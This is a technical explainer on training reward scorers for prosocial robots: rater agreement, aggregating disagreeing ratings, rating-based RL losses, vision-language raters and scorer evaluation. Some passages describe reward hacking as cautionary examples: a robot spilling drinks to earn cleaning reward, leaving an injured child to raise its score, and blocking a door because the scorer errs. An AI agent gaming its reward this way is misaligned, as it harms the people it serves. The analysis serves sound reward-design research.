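Designers usually check how well raters agree before they combine the answers. The plain percentage of agreement can mislead, because people who answer at random will sometimes agree. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

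α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the disagreement between raters who saw the same clip, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the same labels were shuffled among the clips. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means raters disagree more than they would by chance.

The seven clips above give 21 pairs of answers, three per clip, and 10 of the pairs disagree. Ten of the 21 labels are "yes" and 11 are "no", so two labels drawn at random would differ with probability 11/21. Alpha is therefore 1 − (10/21)/(11/21), or about 0.09. With numerical ratings, researchers often use squared differences, so a disagreement between 1 and 10 counts much more than one between 7 and 8.

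Social scientists commonly want an alpha of at least 0.8, and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8. Alpha can be far lower for judgements of people's expressions. In *Chehre* (2026), about 30 people watched each of 2,111 videos of expressions and chose the label that fitted best, and alpha was 0.305.

A low agreement value can mean that raters were careless, that the item was vague, or that the clip allowed more than one reading. In *Human-Robot Interaction Conversational User Enjoyment Scale (HRI CUES)* (2024), a study of how much people enjoy talking to a robot, one annotator took a participant's laughter for high enjoyment, while two others took it for frustration. All three might well have agreed on how much the participant laughed.

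Raters may also disagree because they differ in culture or values. For one image in *Is a picture of a bird a bird* (2023), 92% of American raters accepted the label "bird", while 86% of Indian raters were unsure. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. But agreement on toxicity (alpha) was only 0.33 to 0.44 among people of the same gender, political leaning or ethnicity, so differences between these groups explain only part of the disagreement.

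Some answers may not express a settled view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that designers should ask how stable a preference is before asking how to combine it with others. No formula can recover an opinion that a rater didn't have before seeing the question.

Alpha alone can't separate these causes, and it can be low when raters are mostly right. Pain is rare in ordinary footage. If 95% of all answers are "no" and two raters agree on 90% of the clips, their corrected score is about −0.05, because chance alone would give 90.5% agreement. Passonneau and Carpenter use these figures to argue that labels can be good without high agreement. High agreement also doesn't guarantee good labels, since raters can share a mistake.

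The remedy for low alpha depends on its cause. Designers can drop careless raters and rewrite vague items. If the raters disagree about values, dropping the dissenters or training them to conform will raise alpha, but the scorer will then learn one side's opinion as though everyone held it.

### When averaging hides a minority

Suppose 14 of 20 raters give the teasing robot an 8 for friendliness and the other six give it a 2. The mean is 6.2, slightly higher than for a clip that all 20 rate 6, even though nobody gave that clip a low score. An agent trained on the means would value the two clips almost equally and would go on teasing people who hate it. Using the median would be worse for the six, because it gives the teasing clip an 8.

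An alternative is to train the scorer on the whole distribution of answers, which researchers call soft labels. For the teasing clip, the target would be 70% for an 8 and 30% for a 2. Majority labels hide such splits. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hateful and offensive posts, found that models trained on majority labels were overconfident on contested cases. The study suggests that reward models have the same fault but does not test this. It also warns that a two-to-one split may only mean that one person misread the post.

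For *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026), three native speakers labelled each of 6,731 Arabic YouTube comments as sexist or not. Models trained on soft labels matched the annotators more closely on contested comments but did worse on unanimous ones. Neither these models nor models that predicted each annotator's answer could reliably identify which comments were contested. A scorer that outputs a distribution may therefore fail to signal to the agent when people would disagree.

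A distribution also leaves out who holds which view. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how each annotator would label a new comment. A developer then specifies a jury, for example six women and six men with equal numbers from four ethnic groups. The system draws matching annotators from the dataset, predicts their answers and averages them. It repeats this with many juries and outputs the median of the averages.

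Eighteen moderators of online communities composed juries that gave non-White jurors 2.9 times their representation in the original dataset. These juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The model's predictions of a juror's rating were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts the same rating for everyone. But the jurors never rate the new comment themselves, and a jury can't include a group that is missing from the dataset.

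Ozbey and colleagues apply a similar idea to robots. In one of their datasets, 444 people judged actions such as vacuuming or starting a conversation in simulated living rooms. Each person gave about 21 ratings, and each scene got about three. Their model uses a method from film recommendation, which finds patterns in who liked what and uses them to predict the ratings a person never gave. This improved predictions across the datasets and the types of network they tried. A household robot could use predicted ratings for the people who live there once they had rated a few scenes, but a robot in a railway station would still need a rule for combining strangers' ratings.

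Predicting how individual annotators will answer remains hard. In *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which 15 teams predicted either the distribution of answers or each annotator's own answer. The three best teams overall predicted individual answers first and built the distribution from those predictions. But on a dataset about irony, the winner got 28.9% of individual answers wrong, compared with 31.6% for guessing the most common label. For systems that used large language models, an annotator's past answers helped far more than age or gender did. All the annotators in the test also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test how well the systems predict new people's answers.

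Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling disagreement in toxicity ratings. They trained seven language models on the ratings and measured how much less toxic the models' answers became.

| Treatment of the ratings | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating separately | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | 0.158 |
| Take one rater's answer | 0.146 |
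| Keep only unanimous cases | 0.039 |

Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, which suggests that most of the loss came from discarding answers. Raters differed on about 85% of the chatbot answers, so the last method left little to learn from. The experiment measured average toxicity, not whether the people in the minority liked the results better.

### Comparisons and the Borda count

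Designers who collect comparisons instead of ratings may combine people without choosing a method at all. The usual training procedure assumes that each option has a single value u, and that people choose option a over option b with probability

P(a over b) = eᵘ⁽ᵃ⁾ / (eᵘ⁽ᵃ⁾ + eᵘ⁽ᵇ⁾)

The procedure finds the values that best fit the observed choices. Those choices can also depend on something the scorer never receives, such as who is choosing, which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call hidden context in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They proved that in this case, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, the learned values rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others.

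A Borda count doesn't measure how strongly people prefer one option to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on paying for college and whose users mostly have high incomes. Suppose eight in ten users value information about grants for poor students at 5 and other content at 6, while two in ten value the grant information at 10 and the other content at 1. The grant information has the higher average value, 6 against 5, but it loses 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

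The rule also differs from simple majority voting. Suppose 60% of raters rank three clips X, Y, Z and 40% rank them Y, Z, X. Most raters prefer X to Y. But X wins 60% of its comparisons against each of the other clips, while Y wins 40% against X and 100% against Z, an average of 70%. Y therefore gets the higher reward, but X would have if the designers had left out Z.

Numerical ratings avoid this result. A scorer that learns from them by minimising squared error converges on their mean, so the students who care most about grants count for more. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this can also be dangerous, because it favours whoever has the most extreme preferences. Raters can also exaggerate. Someone who thinks a clip deserves a 5 but expects others to give it an 8 can pull the mean down by answering 1. A Borda count also gives people reasons to misreport their preferences.

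*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares the best achievable average satisfaction with the average that a training method delivers in the worst case. The ratio between them depends on β, which measures how sharply people's choices reflect differences in what they value. For large β, the standard method's average can fall short of the best by a factor of about β or more. Some loss is unavoidable when each person gives only one comparison, but Nash learning, which looks for a mixture of outputs that no other mixture would beat in a vote, keeps the factor to about β/2. The loss on ordinary data may be much smaller than in these worst cases.

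Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a range of values for each option and having the agent act on the low end. They tested this on chatbot data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The test prompts were jailbreaks, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard scorer rated the harmful answer higher for 25% of them. One version of the new scorer did so for 32% when they used its average prediction, but for only 13% when they used the bottom 1% of its predicted range. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness stayed at 66%. Such a scorer would protect the people who hate being teased, but it would also let a few careless or easily offended raters block almost anything.

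### From five items to one score

Once each item has a single number, the designers can combine the items with a weighted sum, as in Byrnes's design. This time, take 0.25 as the weight for each of the four positive items and −1 for pain:

S = 0.25 × (interaction + joy + company + praise) − pain

| | Dinner among friends | Doctor treating an injured child | Empty room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 8 | 10 | 1 |
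| Joy | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Company | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Praise | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Pain | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| **Weighted sum** | **5.75** | **−1.25** | **0** |

The positive answers total 27 in both the dinner and the doctor's room, so the whole difference of 7 points comes from pain. With equal weights, a person with a burnt hand scored higher than an empty room. The heavier weight on pain corrects that, but the empty room now also scores higher than the doctor's room. A robot that could help the doctor would raise its score by leaving. If somebody were hurting the child instead (10, 1, 10, 1; pain 8), the score would be −2.5, only 1.25 below that of the doctor's room.

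In a weighted sum, every step on a given scale counts equally. Going from 1 to 2 on pain lowers the total as much as going from 8 to 9, although the first may be an itch and the second agony. Any item can also make up for any other. Under these weights, four more points of joy cancel one more point of pain, even if different people feel the joy and the pain.

Items can also conflict in real data. In Ali and colleagues' ratings, 20.8% of the answers rated emotionally aware were also rated toxic. A model trained only to reduce toxicity cut it by 0.243, but one trained on both qualities cut it by 0.159 and was not significantly better at emotional awareness.

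A threshold limits how far good ratings can offset bad ones. Suppose the designers reject any clip with pain above 6 and score the rest by the average of the positive items. The dinner then gets 6.75, the empty room gets 1, and the robot must avoid the doctor's room. But a pain rating of 5 no longer lowers a clip's score, and the difference between a 6 and a 7 determines whether a clip is rejected, though raters are seldom that precise.

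With a threshold, it also matters whether you average the raters' answers before or after applying it. If three raters put someone's pain at 3, 3 and 10, the mean is 5.3 and the clip passes, although the third rater's answer alone would have failed it. A weighted sum gives the same result in either order.

The designers can also score each clip by its worst item. They first subtract each pain answer from 11, so that 10 means no pain. The doctor's room then gets 3, its score on both joy and pain, and the dinner also gets 3, because nobody praises the robot much. The empty room gets 1. This rule keeps the robot from running away from the injured child, but at dinner the robot can raise its score only by getting more praise. No rule of this kind helps when every answer is favourable, as in Byrnes's case of drugged people who thank the machine that drugs them.

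Raters never see the weights, so the designers usually choose them. The designers could instead ask people to compare whole scenes, then look for weights that fit the answers. The weight on pain must be below 0.82 if people prefer the doctor's room to the empty room, and above 0.56 if they prefer the empty room to the scene with the burnt hand. A weight of 0.7 satisfies both, but because the doctor's room has slightly more joy and praise and slightly less pain than the burnt-hand scene, not because the doctor is helping. When people disagree about the scenes, fitting the weights to their comparisons raises the same problem of hidden context.

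Who should set the weights on raters' answers depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles: raters can extend the designers' judgement, supply evidence, or hold authority to decide. If they extend the designers' judgement, the designers can set the weights and correct raters who depart from that judgement. If they supply evidence about something with a right answer, such as whether a person is hurt, it makes sense to estimate their error rates. If they have authority over how a robot should treat them, they also have a claim to set the weights, and the designers can't drop a rater merely for disagreeing with the rest.

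## How is the scorer trained, and how is it checked?

A scorer usually has two parts. An encoder turns a clip into a list of numbers that describe it, called features, and a small output head turns the features into a score. Training adjusts the scorer's weights to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the scorer's predictions are from the raters' answers. Designers keep some clips out of training. They use some of these, the validation set, to decide when to stop training, and the rest, the test set, to estimate how well the scorer will do on new clips.

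### Why pretraining matters

A network that starts from random weights would have to learn from the labelled clips both how to detect a smile and that smiles raise the score. With only 1,000 clips, it could easily fit the labels using coincidental patterns, such as the lighting in rooms where people happened to be cheerful. Engineers therefore start with an encoder already trained on a large amount of unrated material. V-JEPA 2, for example, learned from roughly a million hours of video. A simple head that takes 768 features from the encoder as input has only 769 weights to learn from the labelled clips.

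Garcia and Isik improved such an encoder with a small amount of human data. They trained under 2% of the parameters of V-JEPA 2.1, a later version, on people's odd-one-out choices for 200 of their social clips. Training moved the features of two clips closer together when people had grouped them, and moved the third clip's features away. On 50 new clips, the model then explained 16.5% of the variation in human similarity judgements, up from 5.8%. The best model given captions instead of videos explained 13.4%.

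They then trained simple heads to predict social qualities from the features. The tuned features gave better predictions of how positive an interaction was, how intense it was and who dominated, although the tuning labels didn't cover these qualities. Predictions of whether people were communicating got slightly worse. The improvement on positivity is encouraging for a prosociality scorer, since positivity resembles Byrnes's item on joy.

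Pretraining can matter even when data are plentiful. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a model on more than a million recordings to score videos of robots. They measured how well it ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. The model reached 0.64 when it included a pretrained vision-language model, but a network without one reached 0.01. The second network was also about an eighth of the size, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap.

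For Byrnes's five items, designers can train one head on the weighted sum or five heads on the separate items. With squared error and fixed weights, both approaches have the same target, because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages. Separate heads are still more useful because designers can change the weights later without retraining, and can see whether a poor score comes from misjudging joy or from missing pain.

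### Squared error on the mean rating

The simplest loss compares the scorer's guess f(x) for each clip x with the mean rating y, over N clips:

L = (1/N) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

If a frame's score is 5.6 and the scorer guesses 4.6, the frame adds 1 to the sum. A guess of 2.6 would add 9, so the largest errors affect training most. The method keeps the distances between ratings, which matters when an agent has to weigh a small chance of great harm against a small but likely benefit. But like a weighted sum, it treats every step on the scale as equal, whether or not raters meant the steps to be equal.

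### Rating-based reinforcement learning

White and colleagues treat ratings as classes, such as bad, neutral and good. Their scorer gives each step of a clip a reward. The clip's return is the sum of these rewards, though later steps can count for slightly less. They rescale the returns so that the lowest in the dataset becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

Next they divide the range from 0 to 1 into one band per class, choosing the boundaries so that each band holds as many clips as the rater put in that class. If the rater labelled three of ten clips bad, the first boundary goes halfway between the third and fourth lowest returns. If those returns are 0.28 and 0.32, the boundary is 0.30. This lets the method adapt to strict and lenient raters.

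For a clip with rescaled return R, the probability of class i, whose band runs from Bᵢ to Bᵢ₊₁, is

Q(i) = exp[−k(R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁)] / Σⱼ exp[−k(R − Bⱼ)(R − Bⱼ₊₁)]

The product in the exponent is negative only when R lies inside the band, so that class gets the highest probability. The number k controls how confident the prediction is. Here is the calculation for R = 0.8 and k = 10, with boundaries at 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1:

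| Class | Band | Product | exp(−10 × product) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 to 0.3 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.018 | 1% |
| Neutral | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.607 | 33% |
| Good | 0.7 to 1 | 0.1 × (−0.2) = −0.02 | 1.221 | 66% |

The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the scorer gave to the person's answer. It is 0.4 if the person said "good", 1.1 for "neutral" and 4.6 for "bad". Training changes the rewards of the individual steps to make the person's answers more probable.

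The neutral class here is most likely when the return is in the middle of its band, as White and colleagues state for classes in general, but the end classes are most likely at the ends of the scale. The probability of "good" is 74% at 0.85, the middle of its band, and rises to 89% at 1. With fixed boundaries, the loss therefore pushes good clips towards the top of the scale and bad ones towards the bottom, even if the rater saw large differences among the good clips.

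Someone must also choose the method's settings, such as k. With k = 1, the probabilities in the table would be 25%, 36% and 39%, which hardly distinguishes good from neutral. Yet Rose, White and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that k = 1 gave the best average result in four of six combinations of simulated robot and number of classes. In one case, changing the network's activation function raised the agent's reward from 130 to almost 300. They could tell which settings worked because they knew the task's true reward, which they had used to compute simulated ratings. This would be much harder for designers who have only human ratings.

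### R4 and its two guarantees

Kharyal and colleagues call their method R4, short for Ranked Return Regression for RL. It avoids boundaries by comparing ranks. At each training step it takes one clip from every rating class, computes the predicted returns and ranks them from 0 upwards. The loss is the average squared difference between rank and rating:

L = (1/n) Σ (rankᵢ − ratingᵢ)²

Suppose the three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, and the scorer ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. It falls to 0 when the scorer puts the clips in the same order as the raters, however far apart the clips' returns are.

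Ordinary ranks change only when two clips swap places, so a small change in the weights usually has no effect on the loss, which makes training awkward. R4 instead uses soft ranks, which change gradually. For returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5, the ordinary ranks are 1, 0 and 2, while one setting of the soft ranking gives 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5.

Kharyal and colleagues prove that the set of reward functions that minimise this loss is complete, meaning it includes every reward function that puts the labelled clips in the right class order, including the rater's own, and minimal, meaning it includes no others. White and colleagues' loss does not guarantee completeness, because it can exclude the rater's true reward function when that function spreads good clips out too much.

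The proof assumes that the rater has a fixed reward function and applies it without mistakes, that the network can represent this function, and that the ranking is exact. A second proof allows errors in the soft ranks, up to just under 0.45 with three classes and 0.31 with ten. A separate analysis suggests that R4 still recovers the right order when raters make mistakes, provided better clips get higher ratings on average. R4 would fail if, for example, most raters mistook a frightened smile for joy.

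The guarantees cover only the order of the clips, and many reward functions produce the same order. Returns of 1, 2 and 3 for a bad, a neutral and a good clip satisfy R4 perfectly, and so do returns of 1, 2 and 300. An agent would be indifferent between a certain neutral outcome and an even chance of good or bad under the first returns, but would take the gamble under the second. Minimality doesn't help choose between the two reward functions, because both belong in the set.

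### Classification and regression together

In *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, Wu, White and colleagues (2025) combine White and colleagues' classification loss with a squared-error loss, a form of regression. They argue that cross-entropy ignores the fact that a 3 is closer to a 4 than to a 1. That is true of cross-entropy in general, but the objection is weaker for White and colleagues' loss, because all the class probabilities depend on a single return. In the worked example, a clip that the scorer rates as good adds far more to the loss if the person calls it bad than if the person calls it neutral.

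The regression part needs a numerical target, so Wu and colleagues sum the rating over the clip's steps, multiply by 0.5, add 1 and take the logarithm. For a 50-step clip, ratings of 0, 1 and 2 become targets of 0, 3.3 and 3.9. This puts the worst class far from the other two, which may suit a designer who mainly wants to prevent bad behaviour, but the raters never said the gap was that large.

The two losses are then combined as

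L = L_class/(2λ₁²) + log λ₁ + L_regression/(2λ₂²) + log λ₂

The training algorithm learns λ₁ and λ₂ along with the scorer. A larger λ gives its loss less weight, and the logarithms stop the algorithm from making both losses vanish by raising λ₁ and λ₂ without limit. In six simulated tasks, with 2,000 simulated ratings per configuration and no human raters, the combination consistently beat the original method. When Wu and colleagues picked a suitable number of rating classes for the task, it also beat an agent that learned from the true reward.

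### How one label is spread over a clip

When a rater gives one answer for a whole clip, the scorer still has to divide it among the steps. If the rewards for three steps must add up to 6, they could be 2, 2 and 2, but they could also be 0, 0 and 6 or −4, 4 and 6. R4 constrains the rewards even less, since the totals only need to be in the right order.

Other clips narrow the choice. Suppose raters give a robot 7 for cleaning up somebody else's spill and 4 for making a spill and cleaning it up. A scorer that adds rewards can fit both ratings by giving 7 for cleaning and −3 for spilling. But this sum ignores the fact that cleaning was valuable only because there was a mess, so a robot can gain 4 again and again by spilling a drink on purpose and cleaning it up.

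A related problem arises when all clips have the same number of steps. Adding 5 to the reward for every step then changes neither the ranks nor the rescaled returns, so the ratings can't be used to tell the original and shifted rewards apart. But the two rewards can produce opposite behaviour in an agent that can end an episode, because it will try to keep going if every step has a positive reward and to stop if every step has a negative one.

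If clips differ in length, the scorer can use length as a clue. In one of Kharyal and colleagues' tasks, short clips often ended because the robot fell over, and longer ones were typically more successful. A scorer that gave every step the same positive reward would have ranked many of these clips correctly without detecting anything about how the robot moved. When comparing two videos, Liang and colleagues avoid this problem by sampling eight frames from each.

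Another solution is to assume how value is spread across a recording. Liang and colleagues label frame t of a successful recording with T frames as t/T, so a frame halfway through gets 0.5. *Large Reward Models* (2026) labels 11 frames from each recording in much the same way, using 24 collections of robot, human and simulated activity. Nobody has to rate the frames, but like reward sketching, this approach suits stacking blocks better than a conversation, where the kindest moment may come at the beginning.

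### What happened with human raters

Both rating methods have been through studies with human participants:

| | White and colleagues | Kharyal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 20 | 8 |
| Tasks | Run (Cheetah), swim (Swimmer) or do a backflip (Hopper) | Hold an arm's tip at a target (Reacher), hop forward (Hopper), or both |
| Labels per person | 30 minutes of ratings and 30 of comparisons, or roughly 420 and 260 answers at average speed | 100 ratings per task used in training |
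| Rating classes | 2 | As many as the participant wanted |
| Compared with | Learning from comparisons | White and colleagues' method |

White and colleagues' participants rated the agent's behaviour while it was learning. For running and swimming, ratings worked about as well as comparisons or better. Most other trials on the running task ended with a reward above 20, but one participant's ratings led to a final reward below −10, possibly because the participant misunderstood the goal. The simulator had no suitable reward for checking the backflip, so the researchers watched the best results from each method and preferred the backflip from ratings, which is weak evidence that ratings worked better.

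Kharyal and colleagues had participants rate a fixed set of clips. Seven people rated Reacher and six rated Hopper. The researchers trained five scorers from each person's ratings, then trained an agent with each scorer. They measured the agents' performance with the simulator's own reward, which the agents never received during training.

| Task | R4 | White and colleagues' method | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
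| Reacher (closer to 0 is better) | −27.65 | −44.62 | 0.0047 |
| Hopper (higher is better) | 1,410 | 724 | 0.0055 |

R4 also did nearly as well with human ratings as with simulated ones. This is a good result from 100 ratings per person, especially as participants often gave different ratings to clips that the simulator scored alike. However, the design somewhat favoured R4, because participants chose their own rating scales. These tended to have many classes and uneven numbers of clips per class, and White and colleagues' method works less well with either.

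Several things made the task easier than scoring considerate behaviour would be. The scorers received the robot's state and action as a short list of numbers, so they didn't need to learn to interpret video. Participants learned from the instructions which behaviour was better, for example that several hops were better than one. At least seven of the eight participants worked in computing fields. The clips came from an agent that had learned the task using the true reward, so they included good behaviour. Designers who need a scorer because they lack a true reward couldn't collect clips this way.

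### When a model supplies the ratings

A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text, can replace the human rater. In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro a written description of a task and images of an agent attempting it. Gemini first described each attempt and then rated it. A smaller scorer learned to predict the ratings, so the agent didn't have to query Gemini at every step.

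Ratings from Gemini caused a problem for White and colleagues' method. Early in training the agent does almost everything badly, so most labels are "bad" and the scorer tends to predict that class for every clip. To counter this, Luu and colleagues included clips from all the classes in every training batch and gave rare classes more weight.

Gemini also made mistakes. Under cross-entropy, one wrong label can have a very large effect, because the loss grows without limit as the scorer's probability for that label approaches zero. Luu and colleagues switched to absolute error, which equals 2(1 − Q) before weighting, where Q is the probability that the scorer gives to the label. A wrong label can therefore add at most 2 to the loss before weighting. Of the changes they tested, this one helped most. But it also limits the effect of a correct label to which the scorer gives a low probability,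 such as the only rating that records somebody's pain.

They tested the method on three simulated tasks with a robot arm and four groups of household tasks. They used 10,000 queries to Gemini for each arm task and 1,500 for all the household tasks together. The method did best in six of the seven comparisons. For picking up and placing objects, it beat the simulator's own reward, which came only at the end of a task. On a real robot arm, agents trained with the method opened a drawer in 60% of attempts, compared with 37% for agents trained with a simple success reward and 23% for agents that only imitated demonstrations.

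Two rating classes worked best for sweeping a puck into a hole, and three worked best for opening a drawer. Using four made the results worse on both tasks. Luu and colleagues suggest that a half-open drawer needs a middle category, while a puck is either in the hole or not. All these tasks have visible results, and the experiments measured task success, not whether people agreed with Gemini's ratings, so they provide little evidence about how well Gemini would rate kindness.

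### General reward models for robots

The methods described so far train a new scorer for each task or set of tasks. Researchers have since trained general scorers that take any video of a robot and a written instruction. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) adapted an existing vision-language model to score each recording from 1 (no useful change) to 5 (every requirement met). The researchers kept the model's vision part fixed and trained the rest on 45,072 examples.

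Most robot recordings show successes, so a scorer can't learn from them what failure looks like. Lee and colleagues turned successes into failures by changing the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot should score 5 for that task, but 1 if the instruction was to clean the pot. They also cut videos off before the robot had finished. Other models wrote and checked these new examples. Some of the remaining recordings came with human progress scores.

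They then trained a real robot arm on two new tasks, using either the scorer's output or a person's judgement of success as the reward. The figures are success rates over 20 attempts.

| Reward | Move a toy monkey | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Liang and colleagues reported a similar experiment in which their own model raised a robot's success rate from 20% to 85%, and RoboReward raised it to 55%. RoboReward often gave the maximum score for the wrong task, such as picking up the wrong object. Because the same score also determined when an attempt ended, the robot stopped there and learned to repeat the mistake. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) also tested RoboReward, on a simulated task of opening a microwave.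 RoboReward did better than a reward given only for success, but worse than every method that scored individual steps.

*DreamTrue* (2026) relies more directly on human labels. Its scorer judges robot videos generated by a world model. People annotated each video once, marking three kinds of defect as present or absent, and the researchers trained the scorer on 31,600 of these videos. They froze it before using it to improve the video generator. This setup is similar in form to Byrnes's, but the labels describe defects in a video, not the welfare of anyone in it.

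### Held-out accuracy and its ceiling

A test set is useful only if it is separate enough from the training set. If neighbouring frames of a video are split between the two sets, a scorer can do well on a test frame simply because it trained on the one next to it. Garcia and Isik kept all judgements involving their 50 test clips out of training. Lee and colleagues made sure that no task description appeared in both sets, and had a person check every test label.

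Even a perfect scorer would not match the ratings exactly, because the ratings themselves vary. For a given clip,

expected squared error = (guess − long-run average rating)² + variance of the rating used as the label

If individual pain ratings for a clip have a variance of 1.5 and the label is the mean of three independent ratings, the label has a variance of 0.5. A scorer that perfectly predicts each clip's long-run average rating will still have an average squared error of 0.5. An error well below that on the training clips would suggest that the scorer has memorised the labels.

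The agreement between two halves of the human data gives an estimate of how much variation a model could explain at best. For Garcia and Isik's test clips, the two halves correlated at about 0.46, which corresponds to a ceiling of 0.213 in explained variation. Their model explained 0.165, about 78% of that ceiling. That is close, but getting close to a low ceiling is not a reason for confidence, because data this noisy can't show whether the scorer makes subtler mistakes.

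A scorer can also have high overall accuracy and still fail on the cases that matter most. If 50 of 1,000 test clips show someone in pain, a scorer that never reports pain is right 95% of the time. Designers should check each item separately, and report both how many of the 50 clips the scorer caught and how many false alarms it raised.

The choice of measure can make a bad scorer look good. Liang and colleagues tested whether scores rise over the course of a successful video, and whether successful attempts end with higher scores than failed ones. A version of their model trained only on progress within recordings got 0.93 out of 1 on the first test but only 0.31 on the second. A score that simply rises with time would pass the first test, but it would also give high scores to long failed attempts.

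### Calibration

A scorer that outputs probabilities is calibrated if they match how often the predicted outcome occurs. For example, raters should find pain in about 30% of the clips to which the scorer gives a 30% chance of pain. A scorer can rank every clip correctly and still be badly calibrated, for example if it gives half the correct probability each time. This matters when designers set a threshold. If the agent is meant to refuse any action with more than a 5% chance of causing pain, that scorer would let it take actions with up to a 10% chance.

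To check calibration, designers group test clips by predicted probability and compare each group's predictions with the raters' answers. Average absolute error, which *DreamTrue* uses to compare predicted defect probabilities with yes-or-no labels, can't replace this check because it favours overconfident predictions. If 70% of similar videos have a defect, the calibrated prediction of 0.7 gives an average error of 0.42, while a prediction of 1 gives only 0.30. Using absolute error as a training loss favours overconfidence for the same reason.

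In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe scores from a general model that has not been trained on ratings as closer to a rough prior than to a calibrated reward. They note that designers often have to rescale these scores or add thresholds before using them.

### Unfamiliar scenes

Lee and colleagues' results show that testing only on familiar data can lead designers to choose the worse scorer. They trained one version of their scorer without the manufactured failures. On recordings from the robot platform that had supplied its real failures, this version's average error was 0.797 points on the five-point scale, slightly better than the full version's 0.806. Over the whole test set, its average error was 1.450 points, compared with 0.845 for the full version.

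Averages over many scenes also hide differences between them. The larger RoboReward model had the lowest overall error of the 22 models tested, 0.665, but its error was 1.394 on recordings of one two-armed robot. Similarly, a household robot's scorer could work well in most homes but badly in one, perhaps because the people there show joy or pain differently.

Garcia and Isik tested a more extreme change, from videos of people to animations of two interacting geometric shapes. A simple classifier using features from the tuned encoder correctly classified 81% of 100 new animations, compared with 55% using features from the original encoder. People agree with one another about 83% of the time. They first trained the classifier on 400 labelled animations, so the result shows that the features transfer to an unfamiliar setting, but does not show that a finished scorer would work there without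 new labels.

### Why low error does not guarantee a good policy

More accurate scorers tend to produce better agents. Lee and colleagues compared scorers at different stages of training on three simulated tasks, and found a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy on held-out recordings and the success of the resulting agents. But a correlation across a few tasks and versions of one model doesn't guarantee that an accurate scorer will produce a successful agent, and it is easy to construct a case where it doesn't.

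A scorer with a very low average error can still lead an agent to behave badly. Suppose one test clip in 10,000 shows a robot blocking a door to keep its guests from leaving. Raters give the clip a 1, the scorer gives it a 10, and the scorer matches the raters exactly on every other clip. Its average error is only 9/10,000, or 0.0009, but an agent that can choose between all these situations and looks for the highest score will block the door.

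The test set counts each situation as often as it occurs in the data, whereas the agent changes how often it occurs. If the agent's behaviour makes no situation more than C times as common as it was in the test set, then

average error under the agent's behaviour ≤ C × average error on the test set

When the agent blocks the door every time, C is 10,000 and the bound is 9, which is exactly the scorer's error on that behaviour. A low test error is therefore reassuring only if the agent stays close to the behaviour in the test set. Otherwise, the policy can be bad even when the test error is very small. If the test set contains no clips of blocked doors, the bound gives no guarantee.

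Zhang and colleagues test accuracy and usefulness for control separately. A scorer can help a robot learn even if it doesn't measure progress accurately, and an accurate scorer may still be unsuitable for guiding a robot as it acts. To test usefulness, designers have to train an agent on the score and have people judge new clips of what it does. *DreamTrue* does this with its video generator. In the final evaluation, three people label each video independently and the majority label is used, so the scorer isn't used to evaluate the generator that was trained to score well on it.

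## How does the score enter the agent's objective, and does it change behaviour?

A trained scorer affects an agent only once designers connect it to whatever the agent uses to choose actions. They can add the score to the reward, use it to penalise particular actions, turn it into a limit, or sum it over predicted futures. Their choice affects how much harm the agent will accept to succeed at its task.

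### Adding the score to the task reward

The simplest connection is a weighted sum:

R = R_task + w × S

Here R_task is the task reward, S is the scorer's output and w is the weight on S. Changing the reward in this way to steer what an agent learns is called reward shaping.

Suppose a delivery robot meets a group of visitors in a hospital corridor. It can push through them, go round by another corridor or stay put. The scorer gives −5 for pushing through and −1 for going round, which would briefly hold up a porter.

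| Choice | Task reward | Score | Total, w = 0.1 | Total, w = 1 | Total, w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push through | 10 | −5 | **9.5** | 5 | −40 |
| Go round | 8 | −1 | 7.9 | **7** | −2 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

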